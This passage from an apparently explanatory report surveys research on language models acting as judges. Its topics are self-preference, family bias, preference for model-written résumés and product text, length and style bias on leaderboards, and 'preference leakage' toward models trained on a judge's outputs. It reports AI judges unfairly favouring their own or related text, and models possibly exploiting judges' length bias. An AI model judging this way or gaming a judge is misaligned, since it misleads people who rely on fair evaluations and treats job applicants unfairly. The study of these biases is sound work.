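An earlier experiment did find an advantage for a model's own text. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 factual questions, each with a short passage from Wikipedia and another written by a model. Only one of the two passages led to the right answer. When it was the Wikipedia passage, and the model answering the question had written the other, that model was correct just 15% to 22% of the time.

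Tan and colleagues also had the models read each other's passages, producing a table of four writers and four readers. Żatuchin's test gives an own-model advantage of +0.148 for this table, the highest value among the 24 possible one-to-one pairings of writers with readers. This is about 7 points of win rate, because Tan and colleagues' scale runs from −1 to 1. Passages by a model of the same family had nearly as large an advantage.

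Żatuchin's explanation is that a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, whereas in the product test both texts describe the same facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when Tan and colleagues kept only the questions where the model's answer without any passage matched neither passage. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, a model's own passage still had 0.115 more influence than the other model's, compared with 0.13 for all the questions. Models may favor their own text more when the texts differ in facts than when they differ in presentation.

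### Résumés and cover letters

Job applicants now often write with a language model, and some employers screen applications with one. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger candidate.

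Xu and colleagues define the bias as the probability that a judge picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other one, so a bias of 82% means that the judge picks its own summary 91% of the time. They adjusted for measurable traits of the writing, such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. In a second version, the models only polished the human summary and were told to add no facts. The figures for that version are derived from the published regression coefficients.

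| Judge | Bias with a new summary | Bias with a polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

The second column is the better evidence because the new summaries often contained more information than the originals. In one published sample, the applicant wrote about a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version added a degree, a second language and jobs as a teacher and nursing aide. A judge that sees only the two summaries has good reason to pick GPT-4o's. Polishing the original instead removes most of that advantage, and large biases remain.

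Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but no judge compared a human summary with one by a model other than itself, so the table can't show whether it mattered that the judge wrote the summary. Their comparisons between models suggest that it mattered little. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own new summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by 39. After the adjustment for writing traits, the bias towards a judge's own text in six such pairings ranged from −18% to about +16% and averaged 2%. DeepSeek-V3 did show some preference for its own text, but the experiments as a whole are consistent with a general bias towards model text.

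To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held ten summaries, one written by a human and one by the judging model for each of five people, and the model picked four. Without bias, two of the four would be human-written on average. Candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest differences in fields such as sales and accounting. Real screeners usually see the whole résumé, which could make the effect smaller.

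Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote between each judge and the two small Llama models cut the bias to between 23% and 30% for all three judges. But the vote may have made the screening fairer mainly by making it more random. Adding two voters who chose at random would by itself cut an 82% bias to 41%, and the smallest Llama's choices had almost no relation to any trait the researchers measured.

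A test with newer models had similar results. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of those models score the letters. The study included no human-written letters, so it shows only which models' writing the judges preferred. When the judges saw only the letter, they largely agreed on how to rank the models that wrote them (the average rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). When they also saw the candidate's CV, the correlation fell to 0.27 and the most favoured model's advantage shrank by about three quarters.

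When the judges could see the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 above its average for all writers, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But the nine judges as a group also rated these three writers above average, by 0.10 to 0.12. Subtracting this shared preference leaves a self-preference of about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02, respectively. Pagan and colleagues trace most of both the shared preference and the self-preference to a few features that many judges reward or penalise alike, such as how closely a letter matches the job advertisement.

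### Where a shared taste could come from

Models may favor each other's writing because they write alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured the answers' similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

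The convergence is weaker than these numbers suggest. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its reference, and those score only about 0.11. Two answers to the same request score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains. Nobody can tell whether models' answers are more alike than people's without human answers to the same requests.

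If models do write alike, Wataoka and colleagues' familiarity account of self-preference would also predict that judges favor other models' text, because that text may be almost as predictable to a judge as the judge's own. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open, but mention overlapping training data, synthetic data from other models and similar methods of preference tuning. If synthetic data is a cause, the shared preference would be partly a product of the feedback loop, but no experiment here traces the preference back to synthetic data.

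Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each answer and compared the averages with scores from language models, from judges and from reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The scores matched people less well where answers were of similar quality or where the raters disagreed. This is partly a statistical effect, since even a fairly accurate judge will show a low correlation with human ratings when all the answers are about equally good. But a judge that has to pick a winner will still pick one when people are evenly split. If many judges break such ties in favour of the same style, that style will win consistently even though people have no preference for it. This last step is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues compared judges with people, not with other judges.

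### Clearer text or a biased reader

Some of the preference for model text is probably deserved. People also favoured GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, and the new résumé summaries contained facts that the human ones left out. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the Wikipedia passages were fragments of about 100 words that could end mid-sentence, while the models' passages were complete. When the researchers cut off the models' passages in the same way, GPT-3.5's preference for them fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22, on the scale from −1 to 1. The models' passages also repeated more of the question's wording, and the preference was stronger where that difference was larger.

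Clarity does not explain the product results so easily, because people chose the human description in most cases while the AI judges chose GPT-4's almost every time. Exaggerated sales language isn't a good explanation either. In the 2024 version of the study, Laurito and colleagues also used a prompt that did not ask for an attractive text, because the first descriptions had seemed overstated. GPT-4 still chose its own descriptions 87% of the time, down from 88%. The polished résumés support the same conclusion, since the models had instructions to change only the wording.

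Weak models show little preference for machine-written descriptions. Llama 3.2 1B had none in the résumé test, and Qwen1.5 4B chose GPT-4's product text only 53% of the time. This could be because it takes a capable model to notice good writing, or because it takes one to recognize the style of other models. Only human readers' judgments can settle which explanation is right, and the evidence for bias on product descriptions currently relies on just six readers.

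A feedback loop can occur whether or not shoppers find the machine-written text clearer, because a seller whose description wins 89% of comparisons has a reason to use a model next time. A better test would need many more human readers and new human-written texts, which are becoming difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the open-ended requests, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models and did not use them.

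## Leaderboards scored by a language model

Public leaderboards rank models by how often their answers win comparisons, and developers use the rankings to choose between models and training methods. On some leaderboards, a language model decides which answer wins, so its biases can affect those choices.

### From verdicts to ranks

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, relies on human voters. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site picks the models and shows their names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). It opened in May 2023 and had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

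To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each language model a rating R, chosen so that differences in rating predict the votes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, a 100-point lead predicts a 64% win rate, and a 400-point lead predicts odds of 10 to 1. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena's votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model.

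In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo takes the place of the voters (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Each model answers the same 805 instructions, and for each one the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than a fixed baseline model's. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 on three instructions would give 40%. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, so if the judge favours its own answers, every other model's win rate falls. The ranking changes only if this bias lowers some models' win rates more than others.

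*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts drawn from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo scored the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers sampled from the topics with high scores. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt, compares both models' answers with it, and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, producing 1,000 verdicts per model for about $20. Writing an answer first may help the judge spot mistakes, but it also makes the judge's own answer the standard for the other two.

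### Taking out length and formatting

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Dubois and colleagues later found that models could exploit the AI judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people. When they told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

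Their correction has two steps. They first fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × length term + instruction term

The length term is the difference in length between the two answers, scaled so that very large differences count little more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length. In the second step, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term adds 0.6. The total of 0.2 gives the model a 55% chance of winning, which falls to 40% without the length term.

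After this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when the researchers changed its verbosity. The correction reduced the effect of verbosity less for other models. Before it, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 9.2% when concise and 24.4% when verbose. Afterward, it scored 18.2% and 30.3%, so the verbose version still led by 12 points, down from 15. Either some of the bias remained, or the longer answers were better.

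The correction also raised a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, by 20 places. Open models that developers had trained on preference feedback fell the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The falls do not prove that anyone trained for AlpacaEval, because other reward signals can favour length too.

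Length control can remove real differences in quality when length is part of quality. If a model answers some questions fully and others too briefly, and the judge rightly prefers the full answers, the regression attributes part of that preference to length and removes it. To show how large this error can be, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% before length control to 25.9% after it. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ reduced the figure to 12.2%.

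Li and colleagues extended the method to formatting with style control, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the density of headings, bold text and lists. Each feature is measured as the relative difference between the two answers, (A − B) / (A + B), so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

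To test the correction, the researchers told three models to write in different styles. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for as much detail as possible raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the normal one 41.7, so the extra detail no longer helped. The correction may have gone too far when the same model used as much formatting as possible. Without style control, the formatting barely changed the score (44.9 against 44.5), but with style control the formatted version scored 34.9, almost 7 points below the normal one. A likely reason is that one set of style coefficients applies to every model, so a model loses points for formatting that usually helps, even if it didn't help that model. Another possibility is that the formatted answers were worse and the formatting had hidden this from the judge.

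Human voters also reward style. LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, applied style control to the human votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). The ranking changed, and LMSYS described the effect of style as strong. After models began to sound more emotional, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and positive or negative tone to the style features being controlled for. Such a correction can only account for habits that someone has thought to measure. LMArena also warns that a positive tone may go together with better answers, in which case controlling for tone would remove some of the credit for quality.

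### The same judge, asked again

These corrections assume that the judge's verdicts are stable enough to model. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested this in October 2026 with the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. The answers never changed: one set came from GPT-4.1 mini and the other from the baseline, o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged them under eight sets of instructions, which combined three choices:

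- Arena-Hard's usual criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict alone
- no description of the task, or a statement that it was coding assistance

Yorke ran the default instructions three times and the other seven versions twice, with the randomness setting at zero.

GPT-4.1 mini's average score stayed between 49.4 and 53.9 out of 100 across the eight versions. The default instructions gave 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in their three runs, but about 21% of the prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie) between any two of them. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Only 131 of 496 prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

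Putting accuracy first changed the average score by half a point, but it changed 26.9% of outcomes. Asking for the verdict alone had the largest effect, lowering the score by 4.1 points and changing 41.6% of outcomes, mostly because the judge called many more ties. The missing explanation may not be the cause, because this version also dropped other instructions, such as the one to write an answer first. In a separate test in May, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by 0.2 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 4.0, and each changed more than a third of the outcomes.

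Ranks were less stable than scores. When Yorke placed the three default runs on a leaderboard with 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th. Several models scored within about two points of it, so small changes in its score changed its rank. Giving the judge new instructions might change the rank further, but it would also change the other models' scores, and Yorke did not rejudge those models.

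Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, which made them hard to judge. The verdicts on a strong and a weak model would probably change less. Both models and the main judge came from OpenAI, so the test could not detect a bias towards OpenAI's models. Still, it shows that a judge can be consistent enough to rank two models but too inconsistent to label single answers. In one programming task, the default judge gave a decisive win to code that failed all three examples in the prompt, then reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the run. A developer who trains a model on single verdicts instead of averages would include errors like this one in the training data.

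### Judges and models of the same family

Averaging over many prompts would not remove a judge's bias towards models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026) measures this bias with four families of open models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated answers it had written itself.

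Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others does not separate bias from differences in answer quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available support and the other families' answers an average of 46%, but Qwen's answers were also the best of the four, so even an unbiased judge would have favoured them. The Yi judge was biased towards Yi's answers, but it gave them about the same support as the rest because they were the weakest.

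The researchers instead kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge to test whether the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers more than the other three judges did.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (points) | Gap by the obvious method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
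| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

A short calculation shows why this works. The researchers write the support that judge j gives to candidate c as

P(j,c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γ_jc,

where μ is the average, aⱼ belongs to the judge, b_c is the candidate's general strength and γ_jc is the extra support that this judge gives to this candidate. With four families, comparing candidates under one judge gives 4/3 × (b + γ), which mixes strength with bias. Comparing judges on one candidate gives 4/3 × γ, because the candidate's strength is the same on both sides and drops out. In the data, the obvious measure followed the models' strength almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). The corrected one did not (−0.24).

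The average lift was 6.7 points. It hardly changed when the researchers repeated the judging with smaller judges at full numerical precision, but fell to 3.7 points when they removed the Qwen judge. Controlling for two human annotators' verdicts did not reduce it. The judges were fairly weak. They reversed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and matched the verdicts both annotators agreed on only 57% of the time. Newer and commercial judges may have larger or smaller lifts.

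Part of the lift may come from familiarity, which Wataoka and colleagues proposed as the cause of self-preference. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to the tokens in their own family's answers as to those in other families' answers. Adding this difference to the statistical model cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The researchers warn against treating 61% as the share of the lift that familiarity causes. Good answers may be easier for a judge to predict, and coefficients in this kind of model can shrink for purely mathematical reasons. The researchers also measured probability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

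The lift can be converted into Elo points. Suppose two models are equally good, so that a neutral judge would split its verdicts evenly, and the actual judge is related to one of them. A lift of 3.4 points takes that model's win rate from 50% to 53.4%, and a lift of 8.4 takes it to 58.4%:

400 × log₁₀(53.4 / 46.6) ≈ 24 points

400 × log₁₀(58.4 / 41.6) ≈ 59 points

This assumes that the lift adds directly to 50%, that the same judge decides every comparison, and that the lift measured on these four families applies to the two models. It also treats the other three judges as neutral, but each favoured its own family over the candidate. Compared with the average of all four judges, the lifts were 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points, or about 17 to 44 Elo points.

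Even the smaller figures could change ranks. In May 2026, the median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.1 percentage points, and the average lift of 6.7 points exceeded eight of the nine gaps. *Who Judges Matters* offers this only as a comparison of scale, because AlpacaEval uses a different judge and a different kind of score.

### Why agreement with human voters fell

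Both benchmarks' developers justified them by how closely their rankings agreed with Arena's. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) rechecked this with 23 models and found weaker agreement than the developers had reported. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings are in the same order.

| Benchmark | Reported in 2024 | 2025, Arena without style control | 2025, Arena with style control |
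|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.94 | 0.839 | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.815 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.986 | 0.857 | 0.882 |

Goodhart's law would predict such a fall if developers tuned their models to score well with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Some results fit this explanation. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Google's small Gemma 2 9B scored 44.9% and Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 39.2%, although Arena ranked Gemma 74th and Llama 22nd. But Gemma's style may suit the judge by accident. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which is consistent with such tuning but doesn't show that it happened.

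Part of the fall comes from a changed reference ranking. Liu and colleagues used Arena's style-controlled ranking, while the 2024 figures for both versions of AlpacaEval and for plain Arena-Hard used the ordinary one. Against the ordinary ranking, Arena-Hard still reached 0.936, about the same as the 0.932 in its original paper. The voters may also have changed, since *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* concerns their rising standards. But if voters had simply become stricter with every model, the order would stay the same.

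Rankings also tend to correlate more strongly when they cover many models of very different quality. If a benchmark swaps 1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th and so on, its correlation with the correct ranking is 0.94 for ten models but only 0.60 for four. The 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues published for length-controlled AlpacaEval in April 2024 came from 38 models. Li and colleagues got 0.919 for 20 leading models, using Arena's ranking from the same month. Developers had no time to tune their models to the new score, so tuning can't explain this difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the stronger models in their test.

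Ageing prompts or tuning could explain the remaining drop from 0.919 to 0.815. AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple, and if most new models answer them well, the judge has little left to compare except style. Arena-Hard's more difficult prompts held up better, as we would expect if ageing prompts caused the drop. But the drop may be due to chance, because with 23 models the margin of error for a correlation of 0.815 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. The correlations therefore don't establish that a feedback loop has damaged either benchmark. A direct test would have people compare the same answers that the judge compared, from models built before and after each benchmark became popular.

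IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether a model followed instructions about things like format. Its scores had a correlation of 0.919 with the style-controlled ranking, higher than that of any of the four judge-based scores in the table.

Arena is an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues call it a silver standard because voters may notice surface features more readily than factual errors, and Liu and colleagues use it for lack of a better one. If voters and judges favour the same formatting, a high correlation between their rankings partly reflects that shared preference. Training on the judge's verdicts could then make models use more of that formatting without lowering the correlation.

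### What a panel of judges can cancel

A leaderboard can also combine several judges. Li and colleagues paired GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which raised Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena from 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone to 0.965. The gain over Gemini alone, which had reached 0.952, was small. GPT-4 Turbo alone had placed OpenAI's models 0.6 ranks too high on average and Anthropic's 0.8 ranks too low. Using both judges made this bias smaller but reversed it, placing OpenAI's models 0.4 ranks too low and Anthropic's 0.4 too high.

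Biases that point in different directions partly cancel in a panel. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers to Arena-Hard's prompts. Compared with the other judges' scores, GPT-4o underrated its own answers by 38% and GLM-4-Flash overrated its own by 90%. Their method trains a small neural network to pull each judge's ratings towards the panel's average. On 100 new prompts, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The judges also agreed more with each other, as the training required. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges favour long answers, the average will too, and their method may strengthen that bias.

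If every competing family has one judge on the panel, family preference should mostly cancel. But a model from a new developer has no judge from its own family. If each judge adds about 5 points for its own family, as in *Who Judges Matters* (measured against the average of all four judges), a four-judge panel would score that model about 1.3 points below an equally good model from a represented family. That is much less than the bias of a single related judge, but still more than the typical gap in AlpacaEval's top ten.

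In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and one in plain prose. On a scale from −1 (always plain) to 1 (always markdown), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. The average is 0.53, so a panel of all five would still strongly favour markdown. Two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on a small sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

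Length bias varied more in the same study. When one of two answers was almost three times as long but no better, three judges preferred the longer one, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. The five scores average 0.18, so a panel would remove much of this bias but not all. If Żatuchin is right that models share the preference for model-written text over human text, a panel would not remove that preference.

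The main leaderboards each use a single judge. In October 2026, according to Yorke, Arena-Hard's documentation named Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge and offered GPT-4.1 as an alternative. In late 2025, according to Liu and colleagues, AlpacaEval's default judge was still a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023. Li and colleagues compared possible judges for Arena-Hard by their agreement with human voters. A judge can do well on this test partly by sharing the voters' taste in style.

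Keeping the same judge makes new scores comparable with old ones, but it gives developers a fixed target to train for. Replacing the judge removes the advantage of models that had adapted to quirks the new judge doesn't share. If both judges favour markdown, a model that learned to use it for the old judge will keep that advantage.

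## Judging a model trained on the judge's own text

A judge can favour its own style even when it never scores its own answers. Many developers have a strong model write example answers, train a smaller model (the student) on them, and then use the strong model or a related model to judge the student. The student may have picked up the strong model's style along with its knowledge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured the judge's bias towards such students. The version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, added experiments and reversed one of the earlier findings.

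### Three teachers and their students

Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers, producing six students. They used the pretrained versions of both small models because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' answers. Pairs of students with the same base model but different teachers then answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the three teachers judged the answers.

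The study covers three relations between the judge and the model that generated the training data. They can be the same model, one can have inherited from the other (trained on text the other wrote), or they can belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

The leakage score compares two judges, A and B, on the answers of their students, a and b:

score = ½ × [ (W_A(a) − M(a)) / M(a) + (W_B(b) − M(b)) / M(b) ]

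Here W_A(a) is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and M(a) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. On AlpacaEval, the two Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these win rates:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge gave its own student a win rate 9.15 points above the two judges' average for that student. That is 19.9% of one student's average (45.95) and 16.9% of the other's (54.05), and the score is the mean of these percentages, 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score roughly equals the gap between the judges' win rates for the same student, which here is 18.3 points.

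On Arena-Hard, the same students had a score of 28.7%. The difference comes almost entirely from ties, which AlpacaEval doesn't allow and which the formula counts as a win for neither student. If each tie counted as half a win, the score would fall to 17.7%.

### How much leaks

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over both benchmarks, was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was between −1.5% and 2.3% on each benchmark, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Leakage is therefore common but depends heavily on the models involved.

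To compare the three relations, Li and colleagues used Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini and changed the judges or the line of descent.

| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant relatives (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

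In the inheritance tests, one Mistral model was trained on GPT-4o's answers, a second was trained on the first model's answers, and GPT-4o judged the second. The Gemini tests worked the same way. The bias was almost as strong after the extra generation, so a judge can favour a model trained only indirectly on its answers. The differences among the top three rows are too small to interpret, since rewording the judges' prompt moved one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. The low figure for distant relatives may also be due to the use of weaker judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because erratic verdicts push the score towards zero.

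The score also rises with the share of the teacher's text in the training data. Li and colleagues kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that text and replaced the rest with answers from humans or various other models. Leakage grew roughly in proportion to the share kept, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

The leakage score varied more with the training method. In one test, the students first learned from human-written answers. The teacher then only picked the better of two answers to each prompt, and the students trained on its choices with direct preference optimisation, a common preference-tuning method. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. It was −2.7% when the students only saw four of the teacher's answers in their prompt, without any training. The 5.2% result is the most relevant to a feedback loop built on a judge's selections, because the judge in that loop picks answers but doesn't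 write them. But the test changed both the training method and the material, so it can't show which of them reduced the leakage.

The first version of the paper compared Qwen2.5 14B with Mistral 7B and concluded that larger students cause more bias. The final version tested 13 sizes within three model families and found that smaller students generally cause more. The trend is weak. Among Llama 3 students, bias fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion, but among Qwen2.5 students it peaked at 35.4% at 3 billion.

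### A bias that the judge cannot report

Self-preference is fairly easy to look for because anyone can check whether a judge is scoring its own output. Leakage is harder to find because the judge is scoring a student model's output, and the developer may not know what the student trained on. Asking the judge doesn't help. When Li and colleagues showed judges single answers and asked whether their own student had written them, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time. When the judges had to pick their student's answer out of two, they were right 30% to 52% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

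The students' answers do carry marks of their teachers. BERT, a much smaller language model, learned to sort the answers by teacher with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A judge can apparently respond to these marks without identifying their source, as the familiarity account of self-preference would predict. Self-preference itself, by contrast, seems linked to recognition. In Mahbub and Feng's experiments, judges' recognition of their own wrong answers correlated with their preference for those answers at 0.63.

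Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions (7.7%), which have definite answers, so judging them depends less on taste. It was 21.0% on writing and 31.4% on programming. Li and colleagues group programming with the subjective questions because a task can have many good solutions, but code can also be tested, so subjectivity may not fully explain the result. When they grouped verdicts by the reason the judge gave, leakage ranged only from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness and responsibility, so restricting a judge to more objective criteria would probably not remove much of it.

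### Whether the student earned it

A teacher might rightly favor its student's answers because the student learned something useful from it. The leakage score partly rules this out, because if both judges rate a student's answers higher for being better, its win rate rises with both and the score barely changes. But the score would be high if one teacher favored thorough answers, the other favored short ones, and each passed its standard on to its student, even though neither judge had made a mistake. Only people's judgments can show which standard fits users better.

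Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. The table gives the first student's win rate in each pair on those questions.

| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53% | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62% | 68% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini's against Llama's | 64% | 54% | 83% | 61% |

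Gemini gave its own student 13 points more than people did in one comparison and 19 points more in the other. GPT-4o gave its student 5 to 6 points more than people did. Llama overrated its student by 3 points against Gemini's and underrated it by 10 against GPT-4o's. With 100 questions, the human figures have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so only Gemini's bias is clearly larger than chance. The rival explanation accounts for much of the other two judges' verdicts. It also accounts for some of Gemini's, since people also preferred Gemini's student to Llama's.

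Replacing a related judge with an unrelated one can make the results less accurate. In the middle row, Gemini's win rate was 14 points off the human one, even though Gemini had no part in training either student. GPT-4o, which had taught one of them, was off by 6 points.

Evidence from outside this experiment is weaker. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. In a list of about 40 models, it ranked three Vicuna models trained on text from OpenAI's models an average of 1.33 places higher than Arena's human voters did. This difference could easily be due to chance.

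*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* looked for leakage with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching examples for dental hygiene students, and the researchers trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models that had learned from Claude, the scores it gave them should have risen relative to those from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew. They rose in three of 14 comparisons, fell in six and showed no clear change in five. For correctness, scored from 0 to 1, the gap between Claude's higher scores and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for one trained model and shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for the other.

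This is some evidence against a strong effect, but the design could have missed one. Even the smallest training set was entirely Claude's text, so leakage may already have been at its maximum. When judging correctness and completeness, all judges also compared the answers with a reference Claude had written, which would pull GPT-6.1 Sol towards Claude's standard.

### Rewriting and recalibrating

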